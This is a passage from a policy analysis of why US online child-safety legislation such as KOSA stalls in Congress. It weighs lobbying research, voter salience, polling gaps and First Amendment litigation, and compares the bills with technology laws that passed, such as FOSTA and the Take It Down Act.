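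Kang's estimates come from one industry in one Congress, and Kang warns against applying them to other subjects. The advantage for opponents is also uncertain. The 95 percent interval for the $3 million estimate runs from a 2.5-point cut to a 0.1-point rise, and the advantage disappears when the model uses a different formula for how spending affects enactment.

Amy McKay found a similar asymmetry in *Negative Lobbying and Policy Outcomes* (2012), which reanalysed interviews with 776 lobbyists about 77 policy proposals from the late 1970s and early 1980s. She estimated that it takes about three and a half lobbyists working for a proposal to offset one working against it. Lobbyists may choose to oppose proposals that are already failing, which would make opposition look more effective than it is. Still, her finding, Kang's and the results for defenders in the study of 98 issues together make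 it likely that lobbying is better at stopping a bill than at passing one.

### What lobbyists do with access

Lobbyists usually have to get a meeting before they can influence a congressional office. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports the first randomised field experiment on whether donations help people get meetings. A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members who lived in the district and had donated to campaigns. It told a randomly chosen group of offices that the visitors were donors, and told the rest only that they were local constituents.

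Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew the visitors were donors. The member of Congress or the chief of staff attended in 12.5 percent of those cases, compared with 2.4 percent of the others. These percentages represent only about a dozen meetings, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The visitors were ordinary donors, and Kalla and Broockman argued that big donors could get a hearing much more easily.

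The experiment does not show why donors got more meetings. An office may hope for money, but it may also expect donors to be better informed or more likely to vote, as the two researchers said in an interview quoted by ThinkProgress. *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?* (Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez), a later experiment in five states, found that donors had no such advantage when requesting public records from city governments. But answering a records request takes less of an official's time than a meeting, and cities are legally required to do it, so this result does not contradict the one from Congress.

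Access is valuable to a company mainly because it lets lobbyists reach members while they are drafting and marking up bills, as *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*, a study of foreign lobbying records, explains. Meta would probably get those meetings without donating, since few senators would refuse to see its chief executive.

In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued that lobbyists mostly help members who already agree with them rather than trying to change members' minds. Members care about more issues than they have time for, so lobbyists supply research, draft text and information about other members' positions. This help is like extra staff who can work only on the lobbyist's issue.

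Suppose a senator worries that KOSA would lead platforms to remove lawful speech, but her only technology aide spends most of his week on rural broadband. Writing an amendment would take him 20 hours, so she does nothing. A trade association then gives him a draft amendment, a summary of the court cases and a list of six senators with the same concern. The work now takes him three hours, and she offers the amendment. The association did not change her opinion, but without its help she would not have raised her objection to the bill.

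Interviews by Baumgartner and colleagues fit this account. Lobbyists and congressional aides described working as teams, trading daily information on how members were leaning and which arguments to use on them. The theory also explains why researchers find little effect of money on votes, since lobbyists would mostly be helping members who already intended to vote their way.

If Hall and Deardorff are right, Johnson could have sincerely objected to KOSA on free speech grounds while lobbyists made it easier for him and others to act on that objection. Child-safety groups help KOSA's sponsors in the same way. The theory therefore predicts that lobbying will matter most where members already have doubts, and that companies will find it harder to stop a bill that faces no serious objection.

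### Whether companies lose when voters are paying attention

Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business usually wins when voters and the press give an issue little attention. Culpepper studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Most voters ignored these rules, while managers cared a great deal about them and knew more than politicians did, so politicians tended to defer to managers. When an issue becomes prominent, politicians can gain votes by opposing business, and expertise and lobbying count for less.

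Online child safety is unusually prominent for a technology policy issue, so on this theory the platforms should lose. Baumgartner and colleagues also rated how much attention each of the 98 issues in their study received, which allows a rough test of the general claim.

| Salience | Issues | No change after four years | Significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 29 | 20 (69%) | 7 (24%) |
| Moderate | 35 | 23 (66%) | 6 (17%) |
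| High | 27 | 12 (44%) | 10 (37%) |
| Very high | 7 | 3 (43%) | 4 (57%) |

Policy changed more often on the issues that got more attention, as Culpepper's argument would suggest, but the pattern was not statistically significant. Baumgartner and colleagues noted that the press may pay more attention to issues on which change is already likely. The table does not show whether the changes helped or hurt business. One of the four very prominent issues that ended in significant change was trade with China, where business groups had lobbied for the new policy.

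The platforms have lost public fights over child safety in Congress. The Senate passed KOSA 91–3 in 2024, and before the House passed its own version in 2026, negotiators toughened its terms on state law and users' ages, neither of which the industry would have chosen. Congress also passed the law on TikTok's sale in 2024, despite ByteDance's record lobbying that year.

Yet no online-safety bill with a duty of care has become law. This could still be consistent with Culpepper's theory if a subject can be salient to voters while the clauses that decide what a law does are not. Many voters know that Congress is considering a law to protect children online. Far fewer know what a duty of care is, or that the House removed it and kept the bill's name. A House member who voted for the KIDS Act can truthfully claim to have voted for kids' online safety, and an opponent would need several sentences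 to explain what was missing.

Meta's immunity request fits the same pattern, since the company pursued it privately and the request apparently failed once it became public. This is one case, and Blumenthal and Blackburn might have refused the clause anyway. Still, a company that wants to weaken a popular bill will probably do better by seeking changes to the text than by opposing the bill outright.

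Low public attention also protects leaders who do not schedule a vote. Every senator's vote in 2024 is on the record, but few voters know that the Senate majority leader decides whether S. 1748 comes to the floor. A lobbyist can stop a bill that 75 senators cosponsor by persuading the leader to put other business first, without changing any cosponsor's vote. The leader may have made the same decision without being lobbied.

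## The view that support is thin and the disputes are real

Sceptics doubt that online-safety bills are as popular as polls suggest. They argue that polls measure approval of the goal of protecting children, and that few people who share this goal will vote or phone a congressional office because of it. Turning the goal into rules divides informed people over free speech, privacy and the power of the states. Members of Congress who expect no penalty for inaction have little reason to settle these disputes.

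How much voters care about a subject does not determine whether experts disagree about it, so the claim that support is thin and the claim that the disputes are real need separate evidence.

### What the polls ask

The table gives results from two surveys about specific proposed protections. The Pew Research Center published the first in October 2023. Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who campaigns for limits on children's social media use, and Will Johnson, the Harris Poll's chief executive, reported the second in the New York Times in September 2024.

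| Survey | Who answered | Proposal | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | Adults | Companies require parental consent for minors' accounts | 81% |
| Pew | Ages 13–17 | The same | 46% |
| Pew | Adults | Companies require users to verify their age | 71% |
| Pew | Ages 13–17 | The same | 56% |
| Harris | Ages 18–27 | A law requiring a child-safe account option for under-18s | 69% |
| Harris | Ages 18–27 | A ban on social media for under-16s | 36% |

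Support for the four proposals to protect children online ranges from 36 to 81 percent, depending on the proposal and on who answered. In the Harris survey, the same young adults were almost twice as likely to back a safer option as a ban. Most people want Congress to act, but their answers give members little help in choosing among bills.

KOSA's duty of care is not among these proposals. A poll question about it would have to explain that the FTC could sue a platform for failing to take reasonable care in designing its feed. Most respondents would be hearing of the idea for the first time, so their answers would depend heavily on the pollster's description.

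### How much the issue weighs with voters

Salience is the weight voters and the press give an issue, regardless of which side they favour. Online safety has unusually high salience for a technology issue, but low salience compared with the issues that decide elections. In the 2024 national exit poll, voters chose which of five issues mattered most to their vote. About 34 percent chose the state of democracy, 32 percent the economy, 14 percent abortion, 11 percent immigration and 4 percent foreign policy. Online safety was not an option, so the result is only indirect evidence that few voters would have chosen it.

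Gallup regularly asks people an open-ended question about the country's most important problem. In February 2024, 28 percent named immigration. Very few people named technology of any kind that year.

Worry about social media is common. Pew reported in April 2025 that 48 percent of teenagers thought it had a mostly negative effect on people their age, up from 32 percent in 2022. But a parent who worries about her son's phone can still vote on prices, and a member of Congress who ignores the Kids Online Safety Act will probably not lose that parent's vote.

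A small group of parents who blame platforms for their children's deaths cares intensely about these bills. They have lobbied Congress for years, and an installation in Los Angeles in February 2026 displayed images of 50 such children. Their campaign helps explain why the bills keep coming back. The retired teachers and police officers who won a discharge petition in 2024 also cared intensely, but there were far more of them, in every district, and each expected a larger benefit cheque.

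### Why poll majorities shrink

Ballot measures can be used to check polls, because the same public votes on an actual law. Jonathan Robinson, Christopher Warshaw and John Sides compared the results of statewide measures since 1958 with estimates of each state's opinion from national polls (summarised in Morris 2021, *Yes, you can generally trust issue polling*). Polls and results were strongly correlated, and the polls did not systematically favour liberals or conservatives. But the polls overstated support for popular proposals and understated it for unpopular ones, whichever side proposed them.

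Morris notes that polls sample all adults, while the adults who vote on ballot measures are somewhat more conservative. That could explain why liberal proposals do worse at the ballot box than in polls, but not why popular conservative proposals do too.

Background checks on gun sales show how far support can drop between polls and the ballot. National polls put support near 90 percent before three states voted on measures to extend the checks to most private sales.

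| State and year | Voted yes |
|---|---|
| Washington, 2014 | 59% |
| Nevada, 2016 | just over 50% |
| Maine, 2016 | 48% |

Supporters outspent opponents in all three states, so a better-funded opposition does not explain the drop. If parental consent for social media lost as much support as background checks did, support would fall from the 81 percent Pew found to between 39 and 50 percent. That is close to a worst case, since gun owners are far better organised than people who oppose online-safety rules.

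Part of the drop could come from how pollsters word their questions. Robinson, Warshaw and Sides, in *Why Do Ballot Measure Outcomes Differ From Issue Polling Estimates?*, tested this with survey experiments. In May 2020 they surveyed about 3,000 people on paid family leave and government-run health care. Some respondents were asked whether they supported a government-run system, and others were asked about "changing from the current system" to a government-run one. In May 2022 about 6,000 people answered questions on Medicaid expansion, parental consent for abortion, background checks and marijuana. They saw a standard question, one that mentioned existing policy, or one with wording from a ballot measure.

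The three researchers concluded that attachment to existing policy probably explains some but not all of the gap between polls and votes. Mentioning existing policy did not always move opinion in the direction they expected. Their experiments suggest that a poll that leaves out current law may overstate how many people would vote to change it. The experiments did not cover online safety, where many respondents may not know what current law is.

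Such shrinkage would matter most for a bill with 55 percent support, since a bill that starts at 80 percent could lose 20 points and keep a clear majority. Low salience is the more serious weakness for online-safety bills, because it means few supporters will notice whether Congress acts.

### Objections from the left and the right

Whether the disputes are real depends on who objects and why. Only three senators voted against KOSA in July 2024: Republicans Rand Paul of Kentucky and Mike Lee of Utah, and Democrat Ron Wyden of Oregon. Paul argued that people could blame almost any content for some mental health disorder, so the bill would give the government nearly unlimited power over content. Wyden feared that officials could use the bill against encryption and against information on gay, transgender and reproductive health.

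LGBTQ groups had raised the same fear about state officials. That fear grew in 2023, when a video showed Blackburn, KOSA's lead Republican sponsor, calling the protection of children from transgender influence a conservative priority shortly before she discussed the bill. Her office said the two subjects were unrelated.

*Oppose KOSA and the KIDS Act*, a page from 5 Calls, which gives volunteers scripts for phoning Congress, now directs this objection at the FTC. It describes the commission as stacked with partisans and predicts that the government and companies would use KOSA "to police legal speech online." It attributes the bill's failure in 2024 to House Republican leaders' fear that officials would silence certain political views. Each side expects the other to control the agency eventually, so a change of president shifts the objection from one party to the other.

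Removing the duty of care did not satisfy free speech groups. Carolyn Iodice of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) said the House's KIDS Act would give officials "unprecedented power to reshape the internet as we know it", according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, also opposes the act. Its *The House Passed The KIDS Act—The Senate Should Reject It* (McKinney, 2026) describes the package as an attempt to control web browsing and private messaging. Joe Mullin, an EFF analyst, expects platforms to check driving licences or scan faces to work out which users are teenagers.

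Some child-safety advocates object that the same bill is too weak. At a National Center on Sexual Exploitation briefing, Mary Graw Leary, a law professor at Catholic University, said the House bill would shield companies in court and create "an entire industry that has no duty to design their products with safety". Several senators called the package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

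Leary's point bears on preemption, because most of the pressure on platforms has come from state law. State attorneys general negotiated the Meta settlement, and families are suing under state tort law. Attorneys general want to keep those powers, and 21 of them filed a brief defending California's child-safety law in 2023. Frank Pallone, who negotiated the House compromise for the Democrats, answered that the KIDS Act is "a floor, not the ceiling" and that its text lets states pass their own duty of care. Critics reply that companies will still argue in court that Congress considered a duty and rejected it.

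### What the First Amendment allows

Under the First Amendment, courts examine some laws more strictly than others. A content-based law, one that applies to speech because of its topic or message, faces strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The government must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A content-neutral law that affects speech faces intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to satisfy. A law that does not regulate expression faces neither test.

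A rule that switched off the video app's endless feed for all minors at midnight would apply whatever the videos showed, so a court would probably call it content-neutral. A rule that made the app show minors fewer dieting videos would be content-based. KOSA's duty of care falls between the two. It covers the design of the feed, but it requires the company to take reasonable care to prevent eating disorders, and hiding dieting videos might be the cheapest way to do that. Supporters think companies would change the feed, while civil liberties groups think they would hide the videos.

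The Supreme Court has not ruled on a duty like KOSA's, but two of its recent decisions bear on the question. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the trade association NetChoice challenged Florida and Texas laws that restricted how platforms moderate posts. The majority wrote that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts. This reasoning helps the industry, but the majority left open whether it applies to a feed that responds only to a user's behaviour.

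The same decision made such laws harder to block in advance. NetChoice had brought a facial challenge, which asks a court to strike down a law in all its uses, often before it is enforced. The justices said a challenger must identify the full range of a law's uses and show that the unconstitutional ones are substantial compared with the legitimate ones. They sent both cases back to the lower courts. According to the technology blogger Mike Masnick, who has supported NetChoice in court, the Florida judge declined in June 2026 to rule for either side without a trial, five years after he first blocked the law.

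In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires sites to verify users' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for a 6–3 majority that states may keep such material from minors and that the burden on adults was incidental, so intermediate scrutiny applied. The KIDS Act uses the same one-third threshold for pornography sites, which gives that part of the bill strong legal support. The ruling gives much less support to social media rules, because minors have a right to see most of what appears on social media.

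### California's Design Code in court

California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act has had the longest test of any general child-safety law. The act, which the legislature passed unanimously in 2022, covers online businesses that people under 18 are likely to use. The state could seek up to $2,500 per child for each negligent violation and $7,500 for each intentional one. NetChoice sued before the law took effect.

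A federal judge blocked the whole law in September 2023. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, kept the block on one group of provisions and lifted the rest. The judge blocked the whole law again in March 2025, and a year later the Ninth Circuit lifted most of that order too. The table shows where the main provisions stand after that decision, *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026).

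| Provision | Status | Court's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Assess and reduce the risk that children see harmful material | Injunction stands | Probably violates the First Amendment |
| Four limits on using children's data | Injunction stands | Too vague |
| Ban on "dark patterns", designs that manipulate users | Injunction stands | Too vague |
| Estimate users' ages, or protect all users as if they were children | Injunction lifted | NetChoice had not proved its case |
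| Definition of which businesses the law covers | Injunction lifted | NetChoice had not proved its case |

Vagueness is a separate constitutional problem from free speech. California's data limits and dark-pattern ban applied to conduct that a business had reason to know was "materially detrimental" to a child's health or well-being. A company that found its messaging app's daily streaks reduced teenagers' sleep but helped them keep in touch with friends could not tell whether the law forbade streaks. KOSA is clearer because it lists specific harms, but it leaves companies to decide which precautions are reasonable.

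The ruling on coverage may matter more to drafters of federal bills. California's law applies to a service that meets any one of six indicators, including audience data showing that many children use it. The court reasoned that a ride-hailing or ticketing app could qualify whatever its content. Other states defined social media by what sites do, then exempted some sites. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push faces First Amendment hurdles* (2026) reports that judges rejected laws in Arkansas, Georgia, Louisiana, Nebraska and Virginia partly because of such definitions. The Arkansas judge objected that the state's exemption favoured film studios and established media over "the TikTok chef, and the citizen journalist".

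KOSA has a similar weakness, since it exempts news and sports sites that post video of their own coverage. If Congress copied California and defined coverage by audience alone, the bill would reach payment apps, ticket sellers and many other businesses that now have no reason to oppose it.

The Design Code remains largely unenforced four years after it passed. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted in March that the state had agreed to pause enforcement during an earlier challenge and could do so again. Both sides describe the appeals rulings as victories. NetChoice counts five of the six provisions it challenged as still blocked, while the privacy group EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech’s Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026) calls the March decision a rebuke to NetChoice.

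### Where the courts have moved since 2025

Several other laws have fared better than the Design Code. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit left in force all but one of the challenged parts of a second California law, which restricts addictive feeds for minors without parental consent. In August 2026 a trial judge again refused to block that law. According to *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026), he described a personalised feed as a "mirror" of the user's interests and not as the platform's speech. If higher courts agree, Congress could regulate feeds much more freely. This would directly help KOSA, whose duty of care covers personalised recommendations.

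In August 2025 the Supreme Court declined to halt Mississippi's age-verification law for social media (WRVO, *Supreme Court allows Mississippi social media law to go into effect*, 2025). Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the order but wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. In July 2026 the Court also let Texas enforce a law requiring parental consent for minors' app downloads (Law360, *Supreme Court Lets Texas Age Verification Law Stand*).

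In June 2026 a divided appeals court revived Ohio's requirement that children under 16 get parental consent for social media accounts. The lead judge found that NetChoice was not the right party to assert children's rights and had not proved the law too vague (Bloomberg Law, *Sixth Circuit Revives Ohio's Social Media Limits for Minors*, 2026). Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argued for reversal in *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal* (2026). By October NetChoice was preparing to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case (MediaPost, *NetChoice To SCOTUS*, 2026).

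Many of these laws are in force because NetChoice failed to prove enough at an early stage, and few judges have approved the laws themselves. KOSA would probably have a better chance in court now than in 2024, but its sponsors still cannot promise colleagues that it would survive. Johnson is more confident in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* (2026), which treats the two California decisions as a guide to drafting. Johnson advises Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, and filed a brief on California's side.

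### Whether the disputes explain the stalls

Constitutional doubt does not usually stop Congress from passing a popular bill. In 1996 it banned indecent material from parts of the internet that minors could reach, although civil liberties groups warned that the ban was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court struck it down the next year. State legislatures have kept passing child-safety laws even as judges block similar laws in other states. Legislators get credit for these laws as soon as they vote for them, and if a court strikes one down years later, voters may blame the court.

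However, members seem to have learned from the litigation. Gus Bilirakis, who sponsors the House version of KOSA, said at a hearing in December 2025 that "a law that gets struck down in court does not protect a child". Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Roll Call that the House's "reasonable policies" wording was an attempt to respond to the court decisions.

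Advocates have a stronger reply, which is that KOSA's sponsors rewrote the bill to meet the objections and it stalled anyway. In February 2024 they removed state attorneys general's power to enforce the duty of care and tied the duty more closely to design features. GLAAD, the Human Rights Campaign and other LGBTQ groups then dropped their opposition, and five months later the bill received 91 votes in the Senate. The December 2024 version, negotiated with X, barred the government from enforcing the duty based on users' viewpoints and narrowed the duty's coverage of anxiety and depression. Those changes addressed the complaint of House Republican leaders, who still did not schedule a vote.

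The first rewrite is good evidence that the objections were sincere, because the objectors changed their position when the text changed. The second suggests that Johnson's objection was either broader than he said or not his only reason. He had a partial excuse, since only a few weeks of the session remained. But House Republicans had plenty of time in 2025 and 2026, and they removed the duty instead of adopting the December wording. Opposition to the duty itself, whatever its source, has outlasted any particular complaint about its drafting.

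Advocates also point out that industry money supports the lawsuits. NetChoice, which represents Meta and Google among others, is the plaintiff in most of these cases. A lawyer from FIRE was part of its legal team in the Design Code appeal. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which filed a brief on the same side, gets part of its funding from technology companies. Without industry money, far fewer state laws would have faced an early challenge, and members of Congress would have heard less about the constitutional risk.

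Industry money does not account for all the opposition to these laws. EPIC's *NetChoice v. Bonta* lists ten briefs supporting NetChoice in the first appeal over California's Design Code. Three came from business associations, while others came from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Judges with no stake in the industry accepted some of the arguments, including the one that still blocks the law's risk assessments. Eleven briefs supported California, including one from the American Academy of Pediatrics and the American Psychological Association, so experts were divided too.

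### Which objections survived redrafting

The table follows each main objection through the changes that sponsors and negotiators made from 2024 to 2026.

| Objection | Change to the text | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State officials could target LGBTQ content | State attorneys general lost the power to enforce the duty of care | Largely met, but critics now fear the FTC |
| The FTC could police speech | Senate text narrowed the harms; House text dropped the duty | Survives against both bills |
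| Federal law would cancel stronger state laws | Both texts now preserve them | Largely met, though advocates still fear for lawsuits |
| Platforms would have to check ages | Both texts disclaim any such requirement for social media | Survives against both bills |
| Exemptions for some sites make the law content-based | None that removed the Senate text's exemptions | Survives against the Senate bill |
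| The bill is too weak to protect children | House negotiators tightened the knowledge standard | Survives against the House bill |

Roll Call reported that House negotiators made a late edit to the KIDS Act, deleting a clause stating that nothing in the bill required platforms to weaken encryption. The deletion gives privacy groups another reason to oppose the bill.

Negotiators settled objections that left room for compromise. Congress can override some state laws and leave others in place, and it can choose which officials enforce a rule. Most of the remaining objections are harder to compromise on. Free speech groups don't want any official to judge whether a platform's design is reasonable, while the Senate sponsors think a law without that judgment is worthless.

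The age-check objection has a different effect because it applies to both chambers' texts, so a compromise between them would not resolve it. It has not stopped either chamber from acting, and opponents would probably take it to court before it changed many votes in Congress.

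## What separates the technology bills that passed from those that stalled

The four explanations disagree on three points, one of which is whether a stalled bill would pass if leaders put it to a vote. People who blame gatekeepers think it would. Sceptics, and people who stress the advantage of existing policy, expect many such bills to fail or to come out much weaker.

People also disagree about whether the bill stalled because of opponents' money or its design. Critics of the industry point to Meta's lobbyists, and sceptics of that explanation to clauses such as the duty of care, which they say would divide members of Congress even if no company lobbied.

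The explanations also differ on whether stronger public pressure would have changed the gatekeepers' decisions. Sceptics think it might have, but they think too few voters care enough to apply it. Under the cartel theory, leaders answer mainly to their own party's members, so pressure would have to reach those members.

Congress has passed several technology safety laws since 2018, some with the same sponsors as KOSA. Comparing them with the bills that stalled gives a rough test of these claims.

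### FOSTA and the platforms' change of position

Backpage was a classified-advertising site that traffickers used to sell children for sex. Three young women sued, saying traffickers had advertised them there when they were minors, but in 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 protected the site. A Senate investigation reported in January 2017 that Backpage had deleted words suggesting a child was for sale and published the advertisements anyway. That August, Senators Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to let victims and state prosecutors take such sites to court.

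The Internet Association, a trade group whose members included Google and Facebook, opposed the bill until 3 November 2017. It changed its position after senators rewrote the text to make sites liable only if they knowingly assisted, supported or facilitated trafficking. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill five days later. The House passed a combined version, the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA), by 388 to 25 in February 2018, and the Senate passed it 97 to 2 in March. Ivanka Trump, then a White House adviser, campaigned for it, and President Trump signed it in April.

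The rewritten bill gave the companies much less reason to object. But they were also under unusual pressure, because lawyers for Facebook, Google and Twitter had testified that week about Russian use of their platforms in the 2016 election. The companies had little to gain from publicly fighting a bill on child trafficking. The bill's text and the politics both changed within weeks, so it is impossible to tell from this case which mattered more.

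FOSTA affected more speech than its sponsors said it would. Craigslist closed its personal advertisements two days after the Senate vote, saying it could not risk liability for what users might post. Prosecutors had brought only one case under the law's new criminal provision by March 2021, according to the Government Accountability Office. Civil liberties groups now cite FOSTA when they warn that platforms will respond to legal risk by removing lawful material.

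### The REPORT Act and the TikTok law

The REPORT Act of 2024 drew so little opposition that neither chamber held a recorded vote. Federal law already required platforms that learned of child sexual abuse material to report it to a national clearinghouse. The act required them to report child sex trafficking and the enticement of children as well. It also made companies keep the reported material for a year instead of 90 days, because the evidence was often gone by the time police reached a tip. For the largest platforms, it raised the fine for a first failure to report from $150,000 to $850,000.

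The act does not require companies to search for any of this material, so a company that obeyed the old law had little more to do. Its lead sponsors were Senators Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, who was also KOSA's lead Republican sponsor. The House that passed this child-safety law let KOSA expire eight months later, under the same Speaker.

The TikTok law passed despite the company's campaign against it. Two days after House members introduced the bill in March 2024, the app showed users a message urging them to phone Congress, and calls flooded many offices. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 50 to 0 that day, and the full House passed it 352 to 65 a week after its introduction.

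Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, wanted to give ByteDance more time to sell TikTok. House leaders lengthened the deadline from about six months to nine, with a possible three-month extension, and added the bill to an aid package for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan. Senators who doubted the bill could not reject it without also rejecting the aid. The Senate passed the package 79 to 18, and President Biden, who had already promised to sign the TikTok bill, signed it the next day. The package explains the bill's speed in the Senate better than its support, because the House had already voted for the bill on its own.

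Public opinion does not explain why Congress passed the TikTok law in 50 days. Pew found that 50 percent of adults supported a government ban on TikTok in March 2023, 38 percent that autumn and 32 percent in the summer of 2024. The poll question does not match the law exactly, because the law forced a sale and would ban the app only if the sale failed. Still, support for a ban was much lower than the 81 percent of adults who favoured parental consent for minors' accounts. Members had heard classified briefings on the risk from China, and TikTok's American rivals stood to gain its users.

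### The Take It Down Act

Senator Ted Cruz said he got the idea for the Take It Down Act from Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager, and her mother, according to Fortune (2025). They visited his office after Snapchat refused for nearly a year to remove a sexually explicit deepfake of Berry, made when she was 14. The law makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and try to delete copies, and the FTC enforces that rule.

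The Senate passed the Take It Down Act without objection in December 2024. The act was also the deepfake measure in the year-end spending bill that collapsed that month. Cruz and Amy Klobuchar reintroduced it, and the Senate passed it again in February 2025. Melania Trump lobbied House members at the Capitol in March, according to PBS's *Trump signs Take It Down Act* (2025). The president had endorsed the bill in his address to Congress, according to the White House (2025). The House passed it 409 to 2 on 28 April, according to The Media Line.

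Deseret News (2025) gave the Trumps most of the credit for the Take It Down Act and called it the first law on internet content since 2018. That count leaves out the REPORT Act and the TikTok law, which deal with reporting and ownership rather than content. CBS News reported that Meta, TikTok and Snapchat also supported the bill. Supporting it was probably easy for them, because large platforms already had systems for reporting intimate images and many states had banned sharing such images without consent.

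Compliance is easy to check because a site has 48 hours to remove content after receiving a valid request. Digital rights groups objected that small sites would not have time to investigate and would delete whatever someone complained about, including lawful news photographs and satire. The law has no penalty for false requests. Trump had told Congress that he planned to use the law himself, which critics took as confirmation of their fears. Congress kept the 48-hour rule despite these objections.

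No other federal law enacted since January 2025 appears to put a comparable duty on technology companies.

### Narrow bills that stalled

EARN IT, which Senators Lindsey Graham and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2020, would remove Section 230 protection from platforms in civil suits and state prosecutions over child sexual abuse material. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22 to 0 that year and again without recorded opposition in 2022 and 2023. It never reached the floor of either chamber, although control of the Senate passed from Republicans under Mitch McConnell to Democrats under Chuck Schumer in 2021.

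EARN IT deals with the same crime as the REPORT Act, but it would have exposed companies to far more legal risk. Each state could have applied its own law, and some state laws punish reckless conduct as well as knowing violations. The main trade groups opposed the bill, as did the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. They argued that companies would stop offering end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message, because a company that cannot read messages cannot show that it looked for abuse.

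The STOP CSAM Act, the Hawley and Durbin bill now in a proposed amendment to the Senate's defence bill, would create a similar right to sue. *The STOP CSAM Act in US defence bill negotiations and end-to-end encryption* (2026) sets out the text published in June, which would let victims sue companies that recklessly hosted abuse images as well as those that facilitated the abuse. Victims could recover actual damages or a fixed $300,000, with no time limit for suing.

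Suppose police write to an encrypted messaging app 40 times in a year about groups that share abuse images, and the company does nothing. Recklessness usually means knowing of a substantial risk and disregarding it, and a victim could argue that the letters gave the company that knowledge. A court could not hold the company liable solely because it used encryption or refused to weaken it, but a judge could admit those choices as evidence of motive or intent. The company could argue that it could not remove the images without compromising encryption, but it would have to prove this at trial, after paying for most of a lawsuit. The Electronic Frontier Foundation thinks small services would weaken their encryption to avoid that risk.

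More than 100 anti-exploitation groups asked congressional leaders in October to keep the measure in the defence bill. The House version lacks it, and negotiators had not published a final text by 5 December. Mullin (2026) objects in *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week's Defense Vote* that including the measure in the defence bill would sharply limit debate and changes. Even if the measure passed, some of the suits might never reach a jury. Mollenkamp reports that platforms such as Roblox send families to private arbitration, which is why Hawley and Durbin introduced another bill in November.

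The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, a bill on sexually explicit deepfakes, on 13 January 2026, but the House has not yet voted on it. Under the terms described in Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, a person shown in such a deepfake could sue anyone who knowingly made it or shared it without consent. Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the image was linked to assault, stalking or harassment. The bill would not override state laws that protect victims as much or more.

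The bill has unusual allies. OpenAI supports it, the Center for Democracy and Technology endorsed an earlier version, and the digital rights group Fight for the Future says in *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* that the Speaker's schedule is the only obstacle. Its best-known critic is Senator Cynthia Lummis, who warned in 2024 that the earlier version could expose platforms acting in good faith to a flood of lawsuits. Paris Hilton, who says more than 100,000 explicit deepfakes of her exist online, returned to the Capitol in November to press for a House vote (CBS News, *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*).

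### Nine bills compared

The comparison below covers the four laws and five stalled bills: KOSA, the 2022 privacy bill (ADPPA), the 2022 antitrust bill (AICOA), EARN IT and DEFIANCE. It omits STOP CSAM because that bill's outcome is still open. The coding rules below for each column apply to the text and positions at the time of each law's final vote or each stalled bill's strongest vote.

| Column | Coding rule |
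|---|---|
| Breadth | Narrow if the bill covers one kind of unlawful content or conduct, or one company. Broad if it governs how platforms in general design products, handle data or treat rivals |
| Large companies | Opposed if the largest companies the bill would regulate, or their main trade groups, were against it. Split if they disagreed with one another or backed only some main provisions. Not opposed if none publicly fought it |
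| White House | Backed if the president, his aides or a federal department publicly supported the bill |
| Must-pass vehicle | Yes if Congress enacted it inside an unrelated bill that leaders were determined to pass |
| Preemption | Yes if it would override stricter state laws on the same subject |
| Speech risk | Yes if a national civil liberties group opposed the bill, or a main provision, because it would restrict lawful speech or weaken encryption |

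| Bill | Breadth | Large companies | White House | Must-pass vehicle | Preemption | Speech risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Passed** | | | | | | |
| FOSTA, 2018 | Narrow | Not opposed after November 2017 | Backed | No | No | Yes |
| REPORT Act, 2024 | Narrow | Not opposed | No push | No | No | No |
| TikTok law, 2024 | Narrow | Opposed | Backed | Yes | No | Yes |
| Take It Down Act, 2025 | Narrow | Not opposed | Backed | No | No | Yes |
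| **Stalled** | | | | | | |
| KOSA, 2024 Senate text | Broad | Split | Backed | No | No | Yes |
| ADPPA, 2022 | Broad | Split | No push | No | Yes | No |
| AICOA, 2022 | Broad | Opposed | Backed | No | No | No |
| EARN IT, 2020–2023 | Narrow | Opposed | No push | No | No | Yes |
| DEFIANCE, 2026 | Narrow | Not opposed | No push | No | No | No |

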